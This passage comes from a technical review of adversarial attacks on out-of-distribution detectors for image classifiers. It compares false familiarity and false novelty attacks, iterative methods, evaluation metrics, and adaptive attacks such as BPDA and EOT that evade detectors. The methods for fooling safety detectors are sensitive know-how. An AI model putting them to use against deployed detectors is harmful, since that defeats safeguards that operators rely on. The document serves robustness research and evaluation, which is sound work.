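Enevoldsen and colleagues proposed the sum of exponentials because it keeps falling as logits become more negative, whereas the 2-norm starts to rise. All its weights are positive, so a false novelty attack tries to lower every logit at once, with the most weight on the highest. When one class is far ahead, however, the objective behaves much like the maximum logit. At logits of 6, 2 and 1, the top class has 97.6% of the total weight, so a single large step could let another class take the lead. In a false familiarity attack, the sum of exponentials splits the perturbation between raising the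 cat and dog logits, although raising one of them would be enough.

### Why an attack on the energy score is the same attack

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. Differentiating it gives

∇ₓ energy = ∇ₓ(Σₖ exp(zₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The denominator is a single positive number, so dividing by it changes the length of the gradient but not the sign of any entry. One FGSM step on the energy score therefore produces the same image as one step on the sum of exponentials. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) applies the same principle to detection, where increasing functions such as the logarithm do not change the ranking of images.

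Attacks on the sum of exponentials and on the energy score also match over many steps, provided that each step depends only on the gradient's sign. They start from the same image and take the same first step, so they compute the next gradient at the same point and take the same next step, and so on. If the steps depended on the gradient's size, the two attacks could follow different paths. Enevoldsen and colleagues used the sum of exponentials for their false novelty attack on an MLS detector, so their attack is also an attack on the energy score.

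### From one step to many

The gradient of the maximum logit reflects only the class that currently has the largest logit. An iterative attack can overcome this limitation because it checks which class that is before every step. For false novelty, each iteration is a PGD step with the minus sign. It moves every pixel value by α in the direction that lowers the objective, then clips the result to the budget.

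Here is a toy version with just two pixel values. Let a and b be the changes to them, with a budget of 0.1 each, and suppose that the logits are

cat = 5.0 + a + 3b

dog = 4.8 − 3a + 2b

while truck stays at 1.0. A single FGSM step on the maximum logit considers only cat and lowers both pixel values by 0.1. Cat falls to 4.6, but dog rises to 4.9, so the score drops by just 0.1. A single step on the sum of exponentials does better. It takes account of dog's strong dependence on a, so it raises a and lowers b, which gives 4.8 for cat and 4.3 for dog.

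The iterative attack on the maximum logit, with steps of 0.025, does better still:

| Step | Class it lowers | a | b | Cat | Dog | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 5.000 | 4.800 | 5.000 |
| 1 | cat | −0.025 | −0.025 | 4.900 | 4.825 | 4.900 |
| 2 | cat | −0.050 | −0.050 | 4.800 | 4.850 | 4.850 |
| 3 | dog | −0.025 | −0.075 | 4.750 | 4.725 | 4.750 |
| 4 | cat | −0.050 | −0.100 | 4.650 | 4.750 | 4.750 |
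| 5 | dog | −0.025 | −0.100 | 4.675 | 4.675 | 4.675 |

The fifth step would take b to −0.125, but clipping returns it to −0.100. The final score of 4.675 is the lowest possible within this budget. A sixth step of the same size would raise the score, so an attacker should keep the best image found instead of the last one.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced this procedure, with a fixed step size, as the basic iterative method. They changed each pixel value by 1 on the 0–255 scale in each round and set the number of rounds based on the budget. A budget of 8 gives ten rounds, enough for a pixel value to reach the edge of its allowed range without much extra computation.

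Later studies choose these settings differently. Azizmalayeri and colleagues start PGD at a random point within the budget and set α to 2.5ε/N for N steps. The steps add up to 2.5ε, so a pixel value can cross its whole allowed range of 2ε from any starting point. Stoica and colleagues use 40 steps.

Small steps also prevent the attack from overshooting. In Yang and colleagues' radio experiments, the single-step attack became less effective against two of the four detectors once the perturbation exceeded 0.06, but the iterative attack did not.

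#### Separate step sizes for every pixel

In the toy example, b decreases in every round until it reaches its limit, while a keeps changing direction. The basic iterative method uses the same step size α for both, although a larger step would suit b and a smaller one would suit a.

Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore tried RPROP, short for resilient backpropagation, a method from the early 1990s for training neural networks. In an attack, it keeps a separate step size for each colour value of each pixel. If the gradient for that value has the same sign as in the previous round, the step grows, typically by a factor of 1.2. If the sign has flipped, the step shrinks, typically by half, because the method has probably gone past a good value. *Improving the Rprop Learning Algorithm* (2000) explains that methods with individual step sizes are meant to reduce oscillation while keeping steps as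 large as possible.

FGSM changes every pixel value that has a nonzero gradient by the full ε, unless the value reaches the edge of the valid range. RPROP can leave many values almost unchanged, and Enevoldsen and colleagues note that its perturbations may therefore be sparse and harder to notice. To make the comparison fair, they clip RPROP's perturbations to the same ε as FGSM's. Like the basic iterative method, RPROP uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so both methods produce the same image whether they attack the energy score or the sum of exponentials.

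### Informed and uninformed attackers

All these methods require the attacker to choose whether to raise or lower familiarity scores. Enevoldsen and colleagues call an attacker informed if they know whether each image is known or novel. Such an attacker can raise the scores of only the novel images or lower the scores of only the known ones. An uninformed attacker does not know which images are novel and applies the same attack to every image.

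*RODEO* (2025) expresses the informed attack in both directions as a single formula. Converted to a familiarity score, and before clipping, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · sign(y · ∇S(xₜ))

where y is +1 for a known image and −1 for a novel one.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues test attacks on known images, on novel images and on both, and note that attacking both effectively doubles the budget. For example, a known image might score 7 and a novel one 5, and an attack might be able to move either score by 1.5. Lowering the known image's score to 5.5 or raising the novel one's to 6.5 leaves them in the right order, but doing both reverses the order.

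An uninformed attack may not change the order of the scores at all. In the earlier example, known images score 9, 7, 6 and 4, novel images score 8, 5, 3 and 2, and the threshold is 5.5. If the attacker adds 4 to every score, AUROC stays at 0.75, but all four novel images now pass. An operator with a fixed threshold cares about how many novel images pass, and by that measure the attack has succeeded completely.

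Raising every score can even help the detector. ODIN uses a small FGSM step to raise the log-MSP of each image before scoring it. Liang and colleagues found that, among images with equal softmax scores, known images tend to have larger gradients, so the step raises their scores more. ODIN also divides the logits by a large constant. Together, the two changes cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on cropped TinyImageNet images. Enevoldsen and colleagues found no such improvement over MSP in their open-set tests.

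### How realistic is each attacker?

Someone who submits their own image usually knows what it shows. They also need to know which classes the system recognises, but a white-box attacker, who has the whole model, can often find this out. The attacker in the radio attack by Yang and colleagues plausibly knows both. They transmit a signal of a type that the monitoring system doesn't recognise and want it to pass as a recognised type to evade monitoring.

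An informed attack on both known and novel images is less realistic. A person trying to hide a novel object has little reason to make known objects look unfamiliar, and may have no control over other people's images, so results for attacks on both groups are best read as a worst case.

An uninformed attacker might be a malicious program between a camera and a classifier that alters every frame without knowing what it shows. Such a program can set exact pixel values, unlike an attacker who can only change what is in front of the camera. However, Kurakin and colleagues found that many adversarial images still caused wrong labels after being printed and photographed.

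Even the malicious program need not be fully uninformed, because if it can compute the gradient of the familiarity score, it can also compute the score itself. A white-box attacker who pushes every image in the same direction ignores this useful information. The program could instead lower every score above the threshold and raise every score below it, which would reverse most of the detector's correct decisions. This would also correct some of the detector's mistakes, so it would do less damage than a fully informed attack.

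Attackers without access to the model can compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Azizmalayeri and colleagues use FGSM because single-step perturbations tend to transfer better than multi-step ones. A perturbation designed to fool one detector can also make unknown inputs easier for another to detect. In Yang and colleagues' radio experiments, a detector called CGDL flagged 33.3% of unknown signals when they were unaltered and 65.3% when they carried iterative perturbations designed to fool a different detector, OpenMax.

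## Is it easier to fake familiarity or to hide it?

Enevoldsen and colleagues found that, for a detector that uses the maximum logit score (MLS), whether familiarity is easier to fake or to hide depends on whether the attacker knows which images are novel. Faking it ought to be easier, because an attacker can raise the score by boosting any one class but has to hold down every class to lower it. False familiarity attacks did more damage to the ranking of known and novel images when the researchers attacked only the known images or only the novel ones, but false novelty attacks did more when they applied the same attack to every image.

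### The network and the test

The experiment used TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones. Enevoldsen and colleagues used weights that Vaze and colleagues had published for VGG32, a small network with nine convolution layers that reduces each image to 128 features and then computes the 20 logits. These networks classify 84.2% of known images correctly, averaged over five ways of splitting the classes. The attacks targeted only the network for the first split.

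Without an attack, MLS had an AUROC of 0.83. Enevoldsen and colleagues attacked the images with full access to the network, first with FGSM and later with their iterative RPROP method.

Vaze and colleagues trained the network with label smoothing, which assigns some of the target probability to the wrong classes, and this affects how to read the results. On TinyImageNet they set it to 0.9, an unusually high value. Depending on the exact formula, the target for the correct class is only 10% or 14.5%, with about 5% for each of the other 19. The network matches that target when the correct logit is just 0.7 to 1.2 above the rest, and a larger gap increases the training loss. Smoothing was the last change they made to the training of a single network, and it improved detection, raising the AUROC of MLS from 78.4% to 83.0%.

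### When the attacker treats every image alike

In the uninformed tests, lowering all the scores reduced AUROC more than raising them all did at the same perturbation budget.

The false novelty attacks did more harm to the ranking, even though they moved the scores less. The false familiarity attacks could lift the median MLS above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so a typical attacked image looked more familiar than almost any unaltered one. The false novelty attacks never got the median below the 1st percentile.

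For example, suppose two known images score 10 and 6, and two novel ones score 5 and 3. An attack can raise any score by 8, but a false novelty attack lowers known scores by 6 and novel scores by only 2.

| Attack | Known | Known | Novel | Novel | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Raise every score | 18 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 1 |
| Lower every score | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
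| Raise novel scores only | 10 | 6 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| Lower known scores only | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.25 |

Raising every score by the same amount, however large, doesn't change their order. Lowering the scores does damage because the known images lose more than the novel ones, so the known image that started at 6 ends up below both novel images. When the attacker can choose which images to alter, faking familiarity does more harm because the upward shift is larger.

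Enevoldsen and colleagues found the same pattern when they tracked known and novel images separately. Their false familiarity attacks raised the scores of both groups together, which largely preserved the ranking. Their false novelty attacks tended to lower the scores of known images more than those of novel images.

A bigger drop for known images doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Halving the four original scores gives 5, 3, 2.5 and 1.5. The known images lose more than the novel ones, but AUROC is still 1. A known image falls below a novel one only if its extra loss exceeds its original lead. As an attack brings the scores closer together, those leads shrink, and small differences in how individual images respond can change the order.

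### Why known images have further to fall

The drops may be unequal because, under the familiarity hypothesis, novel images activate fewer familiar features to begin with, so an attacker has less to suppress. Adding familiar features, however, can work on both novel and familiar images.

The arithmetic of the logits supports the same conclusion if the average logit is nearly constant here, as it was in Dietterich and Guyer's PASCAL network, because MLS cannot fall below that average. On the smoothed VGG32 network, a known image that exactly meets its training target has a top logit only about 0.7 to 1.1 above its average, so its score could fall by no more than that. Most novel images start closer to the average, so their scores could fall by even less. This would explain both why the known images lost more and why the attacks could not push the median below the 1st percentile, but Enevoldsen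 and colleagues did not measure the average logit.

They did measure how far each image's MLS moved, while trying to turn the reaction to an attack into a detection score. The movement correlated strongly with the image's original MLS, and known and novel images that started with the same MLS moved by similar amounts. The movement therefore seems to depend on the starting score, and whether an image is known or novel seems to matter mainly because known images tend to start higher.

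The steeper gradients that Liang and colleagues reported for known images could also be responsible, because a downward step would then lower those images' scores more. But ODIN's upward step relies on the same effect and did not improve results in the open-set tests by Enevoldsen and colleagues, so this explanation is less convincing for their network.

The uninformed results are easiest to interpret at small budgets. At a budget of about 0.3, every false novelty objective brought AUROC to roughly 0.5, the level of guessing, but much of that drop may have come from the perturbation acting as noise. Enevoldsen and colleagues point out that very large perturbations are clearly visible and produce random scores, which would also give an AUROC of 0.5.

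### When the attacker knows which images are novel

An informed attacker can alter only the known images or only the novel ones. This never makes the attack less effective, provided that the attack moves every score in the intended direction. Suppose that an uninformed false novelty attack has pushed a known image's score below a novel image's score. If the attacker had left the novel image untouched, its score would be even higher, so the pair would still be in the wrong order. For the same reason, a false familiarity attack can leave the known images untouched. Informed attacks also alter fewer images.

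The improvement was large, and it reversed the result of the comparison. Enevoldsen and colleagues obtained these figures for informed attacks on MLS:

| Attack | Method | Budget ε | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.83 | 17% |
| False familiarity, novel images only | FGSM | 0.07 | 0.12 | 88% |
| False familiarity, novel images only | Iterative | 0.07 | 0.01 | 99% |
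| False novelty, known images only | FGSM | 0.04 | 0.34 | 66% |
| False novelty, known images only | Iterative | 0.07 | 0.06 | 94% |

The last column is the share of known–novel pairs in which the novel image has the higher score, which equals one minus the AUROC. All four attacks made the detector worse than guessing. When Enevoldsen and colleagues raised the novel scores and lowered the known ones in the same test, both FGSM and the iterative method almost completely reversed the ranking.

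The false familiarity attack had a larger budget than the false novelty attack in the two FGSM figures, so the iterative figures are a better comparison. With both budgets at 0.07, false familiarity left 1% of pairs in the right order and false novelty left 6%. Enevoldsen and colleagues also ran informed FGSM attacks over a range of budgets, and the false familiarity attacks reached lower AUROCs there too.

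Both iterative attacks drove AUROC so close to zero, its minimum, that it is hard to tell from those results how much easier one attack is than the other. Comparing the smallest budget at which each attack reached an AUROC of, for example, 0.5 would show the difference better.

The false novelty attacks succeeded even though they could not bring the median known score below the 1st percentile of the original scores. An attack only has to push a known image's score below those of the novel images, many of which score well above the 1st percentile. The limit on how far an attacker can lower MLS therefore gave the detector almost no protection.

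### How much did iteration add?

For false familiarity, switching from FGSM to the iterative method with the same budget reduced AUROC from 0.12 to 0.01, so the attack's improvement must come from the method.

The false novelty comparison is less clear. AUROC fell from 0.34 to 0.06, but the budget also rose from 0.04 to 0.07. Enevoldsen and colleagues say in the text that the iterative attacks use "the same or even smaller" budgets, which conflicts with the values they list under the figure. If the listed values are right, the larger budget may account for part of the drop.

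The paper does not explain why the single-step attack, FGSM, had a budget of only 0.04. That budget may have worked best, because a larger single step can overshoot. If so, raising it to 0.07 would not have helped, and the comparison is fairer than it looks.

The size of these perturbations is also unclear. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.07 is about 18/255 and 0.04 is about 10/255, both above the 8/255 that many studies of small images use. But researchers often standardise pixel values before passing them to an image network, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. For ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation is usually about 0.225 on the 0 to 1 scale. If Enevoldsen and colleagues applied the budget after this step, 0.07 would correspond to only about 4/255 and 0.04 to about 2/255.

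Their paper doesn't make clear which scale they used, and it links to the network's weights but not to any code for the attacks. They comment that the largest perturbations are visible, but that could be true of a budget of 0.3 on either scale, since it is about 77/255 on one and 17/255 on the other. The comparisons between attacks at the same budget still hold, but this network can't safely be called more or less robust than one that another team attacked at 8/255.

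### Which objective worked best?

No single objective won in every setting:

| Setting | Objective that moved MLS furthest | Objective with the lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed false familiarity | Maximum logit | Log-MSP, then maximum logit |
| Uninformed false novelty | 2-norm | Maximum logit below ε = 0.1; 2-norm above 0.3 |
| Informed false familiarity | Maximum logit | Maximum logit |
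| Informed false novelty | 2-norm | 2-norm |

For informed attackers, the objective that changed familiarity scores the most also did the most damage. Raising a novel image's score or lowering a known image's score brings that image closer to swapping ranks with images from the other group.

At small budgets, uninformed attackers did better with log-MSP as their objective than with the maximum logit, even though log-MSP moved the scores less. Their success depends on moving the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images by different amounts. Log-MSP raises MLS less directly than the maximum logit does, and its effect may vary more from image to image, though Enevoldsen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

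The sum of exponentials did not produce the lowest AUROC in any of the four settings. This is a little surprising because, unlike the 2-norm, it rewards pushing logits below zero, which was meant to help false novelty attacks.

That advantage would disappear if this network's logits always sum to about zero. The logits could not then all be negative, and the lowest possible MLS would be about zero, reached when every logit is equal. Minimising the 2-norm pushes the logits towards that same point, so its supposed weakness would not hurt the attacker. On a network whose logits can all fall together, the sum of exponentials might work better than the 2-norm.

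### Was the prediction right?

Dietterich and Guyer were confident that attackers could raise a logit, but said only that they might be able to lower enough logits to cause false alarms. The results support them on the size of the shifts, since attacks pushed the median score past the top 1% of original scores but could not push it into the bottom 1%. The smaller downward shift was still enough on this network for the iterative false novelty attack to put 94% of known–novel pairs in the wrong order, a stronger effect than their wording suggests.

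Enevoldsen and colleagues note that the prediction did not account for the attacker's knowledge. They conclude that easily raised logits lead to effective false familiarity attacks only when the attacker is informed. This holds for the ranking, but an uninformed attack can still hide novel images at a fixed threshold.

### One small network

The evidence comes from one architecture and the first of five class splits of one dataset. Results can differ between splits even without an attack. In an earlier test with a simpler training recipe, Vaze and colleagues found that the standard deviation across the five splits for ordinary TinyImageNet classifiers was 4.8 percentage points for accuracy and 1.4 points for the AUROC of their maximum softmax probability (MSP). The choice of split is very unlikely to explain differences as large as that between 0.83 and 0.12, but it could explain the order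 of the objectives, particularly where two of them gave similar results.

The network's size may also matter. It has 128 features for only 20 classes, so the classes can have largely separate directions in feature space. False novelty could be harder to cause on an ImageNet network whose classes overlap, or it could be easier because the larger images give the attacker more pixel values to change.

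Label smoothing may have made familiarity look easier to fake than it usually is. During training, it penalised this network for raising the correct logit far above the others, even on images the network recognised perfectly. This limited how high the original scores went, but an attacker faced no such penalty for exceeding them. Ordinary labels keep rewarding a larger gap, which could spread the known scores upwards and make their 99th percentile harder to pass.

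Enevoldsen and colleagues also list their choice of score as a limitation. All four of their objectives can be used against MSP, but they measured the damage almost entirely with MLS. Because MSP cannot exceed 1, raising it for every image could squeeze the scores together near that limit. That might harm the ranking in a way that raising every MLS did not.

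## How should an attacked detector be tested?

Enevoldsen and colleagues altered images to change the familiarity score, then checked whether known images still ranked above novel ones. Other researchers alter images to change the classifier's label, then check whether the detector flags the altered images. Both groups call a poor result a lack of robustness, but a detector can do well on one test and badly on the other.

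### Three failures under one name

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates two failures with a system that recognises traffic signs. In the first, false familiarity, an attacker alters a picture of a mailbox, a novel object, and the detector accepts it. The classifier then labels it a stop sign, and the system takes the wrong action. In the second, false novelty, the attacker alters a picture of a real stop sign and the detector rejects it, so the system doesn't respond to the sign.

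An attacker could also alter the stop sign so that the classifier labels it a speed limit sign while the detector still accepts it. This is an undetected misclassification, and it requires a different test:

| Failure | Original image | What goes wrong | Groups the test compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| False familiarity | Novel | The detector accepts it | Altered novel and known images |
| False novelty | Known | The detector rejects it | Altered known and novel images |
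| Undetected misclassification | Known | The classifier mislabels it and the detector accepts it | Altered known and unaltered known images |

A test for undetected misclassification needs only images of known classes, some altered and some not. Its AUROC is the probability that a random unaltered image gets a higher familiarity score than a random altered one.

### Should a detector flag an altered known image?

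Chen and colleagues say that it should not. By their definition, a perturbation that doesn't change what an image shows doesn't change whether the image is known or novel. They measure a detector's error under attack as

error = ½ × (share of known images an attacker can get rejected + share of novel images an attacker can get accepted)

Rejecting an altered stop sign counts as a mistake, even if the classifier mislabels it. Any real attack gives only a lower bound on this error, because a better search might find perturbations that the attack missed.

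To support their view, Chen and colleagues used PGD to attack the classifier's labels with a budget of only 1/255, then ran nine detectors on the altered images. With thresholds that accept 95% of unaltered known images, the detectors flagged between 4.0% and 13.0% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and between 0.1% and 8.1% of the altered CIFAR-100 images. Chen and colleagues conclude that these images are closer to the known data than to novel data. The low rates are weak evidence for this, because they would be just as low if the images were abnormal and the detectors had missed it. Their definition rests on the view that an image's content determines whether it is known, so it doesn't depend on this experiment.

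In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues expect a detector to flag such images. They reason that detectors exist to protect deployed classifiers, so one that misses a well-known threat is not ready for real use. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) set a precedent for this expectation by proposing a single method for both tasks.

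Lorenz and colleagues accept that an altered known image doesn't come from a completely different distribution, but add that the network's attention changes. They measure this with Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the label. A detector could look for changes in the heatmap, but these aren't a reliable sign of an attack. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, fooled the classifiers every time but left many heatmaps almost unchanged.

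When a classifier mislabels an altered stop sign, Chen and colleagues count rejecting the image as an error, while Lorenz and colleagues count accepting it as one. The detector should accept the image if "unknown" means that the object belongs to none of the known classes, but reject it if "unknown" means that nobody should act on the label. The first meaning fits open-set recognition better, but an operator worried about wrong actions also needs to know how often the detector accepts misclassified images. The two results should be reported separately, because averaging them would reward a detector for rejecting an image in one test and penalise it for the same decision in the other.

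Familiarity scores do very badly at detecting misclassifications. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 attacked with PGD at 4/255, MSP had an AUROC of 4.1% and MLS had 0.1%. The altered images nearly always looked more familiar than the originals, so an operator who also flagged unusually high scores could catch many of them, but an attacker who knew about that rule could stop raising the score before it was high enough to be flagged.

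### What AUROC conceals

As the earlier examples showed, an attack can leave AUROC intact and still get novel images past a fixed threshold. In the informed tests by Enevoldsen and colleagues, the median MLS of the altered novel images rose above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so at least half of them would pass any threshold below that percentile. A threshold that accepts 95% of known images is normally far lower, so probably much more than half would pass it.

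The uninformed attacks raised the known images' scores too, so AUROC fell much less than under the informed attacks. If the objective and budget are the same, both attacks alter the novel images identically, because an FGSM step depends only on the image and the network. At a fixed threshold, the detector therefore accepts the same novel images under both attacks, even though AUROC makes the informed attack look much more harmful.

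AUROC also covers the full range of thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. In these results, the AUROC looks tolerable but FPR95 does not:

| Detector and attack | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, traffic signs, known and novel images altered at 1/255 (Chen and colleagues) | 73.3% | 97.6% |
| MSP, CIFAR-10, known images altered at 2/255 (Stoica and colleagues) | 68.4% | 74.2% |
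| Energy, CIFAR-10, known images altered at 2/255 (Stoica and colleagues) | 72.3% | 83.2% |

On traffic signs, MSP had an FPR95 of only 1.1% before the attack. In Stoica and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the energy score looks better than MSP by AUROC but worse by FPR95.

FPR95 can also be misleading. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attack doesn't change the novel images, so the detector accepts no more of them at a fixed threshold. FPR95 rises because the attack lowers the known images' scores, and the threshold must then be lowered until the detector again accepts 95% of them. If an operator had set the threshold on clean images, the detector would accept the same novel images as before but reject many more known ones. A false novelty test should therefore report how many known images the detector rejects at the original threshold.

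### Attacking one group or both

Whether a test alters known images, novel images or both can change which detector looks better. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, a type of image network, with a budget of 8/255. Its known classes came from CIFAR-10, and the AUROCs are averages over eight sets of novel images:

| Score | No attack | Known images altered | Novel images altered | Both altered |
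|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |

MSP looks more robust when the attack alters only known images, and the Mahalanobis distance looks more robust when it alters only novel ones. Running just one of these tests could therefore make either detector look better, depending on the test chosen. When the attack alters both groups, neither score ranks the images usefully.

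Altering both known and novel images is a harder test than altering only one group because the two shifts in score add up. A known image still scores higher than a novel one only if its original lead is larger than both shifts combined.

This applies only to the ranking. At a fixed threshold, altering a known image doesn't help a novel one pass, because each image's score is compared with the threshold separately. The AUROC with both groups altered is a useful worst case, but the error rates for known and novel images at the chosen threshold are more useful to an operator. The formula by Chen and colleagues averages these two rates.

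### Attacks on the whole detector

An adaptive attack targets the whole detector, including any defenses its designers added. Without one, a test may show only that the detector catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows that a small change to an attack may be enough to evade a detector. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, a Mahalanobis detector caught every altered image when the attack ignored the detector. The attacker then minimised a classification loss plus the Mahalanobis distance multiplied by a small weight, λ. Detection fell to zero, while the attack still achieved its classification goal at least 99% of the time for values of λ up to 0.02. The attack also evaded a second detector fitted to separate data, so the attacker didn't need the exact detector in use.

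#### Masked gradients

PGD can find a weakness only if the gradient points towards it. If a defence rounds pixel values, for example, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and PGD makes no progress even if many perturbations would fool the detector. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a weak detector look robust.

An attacker can get around a step that has no useful gradient by running it normally to compute the score, then replacing it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

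Azizmalayeri and colleagues check for masking by transferring perturbations from other models. If a transferred attack does more damage than a direct one, the direct attack is probably making poor use of its access to the detector. When they altered both groups of images for their own adversarially trained detector, AUROC was between 0.865 and 0.928 under transferred attacks and 0.693 under the direct attack. The direct attack was stronger, as expected, but this doesn't prove that it was the strongest possible.

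#### Defences that use randomness

Some detectors add random noise to an image or process randomly chosen parts of it. An attack that follows the gradient from one random draw may fail on the next. The attacker can instead average over N draws:

average gradient = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(x; rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the random choice in draw i. Averaging reduces the effect of any one draw and helps find a perturbation that works for most draws. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

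*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses an adaptive attack, which combines EOT and BPDA, against a detector of defects in product images. On the MVTec-AD dataset, AUROC was 97.7% without an attack. With attacks at 8/255, it fell to 78.2% under FGSM, 76.2% under ordinary PGD and 67.1% under the adaptive attack. Testing with ordinary PGD alone would have overstated the detector's AUROC under attack by about nine points. On the VisA dataset, however, the adaptive attack was slightly weaker than PGD. Running several attacks and reporting the worst result is therefore safer than assuming the most elaborate attack is the strongest.

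The same concern applies to ROSS, a detector by Stoica and colleagues that scores 25 noisy copies of each image. The attacks in their main tests follow the gradient of the underlying score, and they discuss adaptive attacks separately.

### TriScore before and after an adaptive attack

*TriScore* shows how much an adaptive attack can change a detector's test results. The detector combines three signs of novelty: an energy score, a measure of how easily the classifier's top choice could change, and a measure of how much its probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. It gives more weight to whichever sign is most unusual for the image, on the reasoning that it is harder for an attacker to hide all three at once.

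The main test covered ten attacks on four ImageNet networks. Each attack tried to change the label and ignored the detector, and the test compared altered known images with clean ones. It therefore measured undetected misclassification and involved no attacks on novel images. TriScore had the highest mean AUROC of the 16 detectors on every network:

| Network | MSP | MLS | Best other detector | TriScore | Altered images TriScore flagged |
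|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.6% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| RegNet | 61.4% | 69.3% | 71.1% | 72.0% | 10.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.4% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 63.1% | 6.4% |
| Swin-T | 60.0% | 59.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% | 6.8% |

The last column uses a threshold that flags 5% of clean images. Random flagging at that rate would catch 5% of the altered images, and TriScore did barely better than that on the two transformer networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. ResNet-50 had the lowest AUROC but the highest detection rate.

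*TriScore* also reports a measure called FPR@95, which is the reverse of FPR95 as defined earlier. It is the share of clean known images that the detector flags when the threshold catches 95% of the altered ones, so the two figures are not comparable.

Even when papers use the same measure, an attack's name and budget are not enough to make their results comparable. Lorenz and colleagues and *TriScore* both tested the energy score on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Their AUROCs were close under FGSM (74.4% and 73.5%) and DeepFool (63.8% and 61.0%), but under PGD at 4/255, Lorenz and colleagues reported 0.1% and *TriScore* reported 49.4%. Differences in how the teams set up PGD may explain the gap.

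#### The trade-off weight

The adaptive test used the two-gradient attack described earlier, with full access to TriScore. Each step was

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(u + λv))

Here u and v are the gradients for changing the label and evading the detector, both scaled to length one, and λ is the weight of v relative to u. At λ = 0 the attack ignores the detector. At λ = 1 both aims have equal weight, and at higher values evading the detector matters more.

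One part of TriScore divides by the size of a gradient, so differentiating it exactly would require second derivatives. The attack recomputed the gradient's size at every step but treated it as a constant when calculating v, which is a form of BPDA. Before the attack, the researchers checked that their differentiable version of TriScore gave the same scores on clean images as the deployed one, because otherwise they might have attacked a different detector.

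The attack took 40 steps with a budget of 4/255, on 2,000 images per network. The researchers counted a success only when the classifier mislabelled an image and the detector failed to flag it, again with a threshold that flags 5% of clean images. They required both because an attack could achieve either one every time and still be useless. For example, an unaltered image usually evades the detector, but the classifier usually labels it correctly.

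| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

At the best λ for each network, between 86% and 99% of images were both mislabelled and undetected. Swin-T looked the safest when the attack ignored the detector, with a rate of 16.3%, but was the least safe when the attack took the detector into account, with a rate of 99.3%.

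Testing only λ = 4 would have made TriScore look much safer than it is, because the attack's success rates are low at that value. The joint rates there are almost the same as the rates at which the networks mislabelled these images before the attack (24.4%, 14.7%, 20.0% and 19.0%, in the order of the table). This suggests that the attack optimised almost entirely for evasion and changed few labels.

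The high rates at the best λ are not due to images that the classifiers had already mislabelled. Of the images they originally labelled correctly, the attack changed the label of at least 99.7%, and 85% to 99% were both mislabelled and undetected. These rates may still understate the danger, because the attack made only one attempt per image.

The same altered images also evaded MSP and MLS at least 99% of the time, although the attack didn't target either score. One likely reason is that the attack lowers TriScore's energy-based sign of novelty by raising the logits, which tends to raise MLS too. Going back to either of these simpler scores would therefore not have helped. The *TriScore* paper claims robustness only against attacks that ignore the detector.

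Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing, from strong standard attacks, through larger datasets and planned countermeasures, to adaptive attacks and altered novel images. They ask that every new detector be tested at the first level at least, and they don't regard defence against adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal for these detectors. But testing only at the first level doesn't measure false familiarity, the failure that matters most to someone trying to keep novel objects out.

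### What a sound test reports

*Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking the detector directly, checking that perturbations stay within the budget, and reporting how often the attack succeeds. Together with the problems above, this suggests that a sound test should report:

- which failure it counts, and whether it alters known images, novel images or both
- results without an attack, and error rates under attack at a threshold set on clean known images, alongside AUROC
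- the budget and pixel scale, the number and size of steps, and any random restarts
- the worst result from several attacks, including an adaptive one that handles any randomness or masked gradients
- for undetected misclassification, the joint success rate over a range of λ, counting only images that the classifier originally labelled correctly

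## Does the weakness extend to other datasets, networks and scores?

Attacks on familiarity scores also succeed on other image datasets, on much larger networks and on scores that measure distance instead of confidence. The evidence is strong for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score, but mostly indirect for the maximum logit score (MLS), because few researchers have attacked it directly since Enevoldsen and colleagues did so on TinyImageNet.

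### Five ordinary detectors on CIFAR

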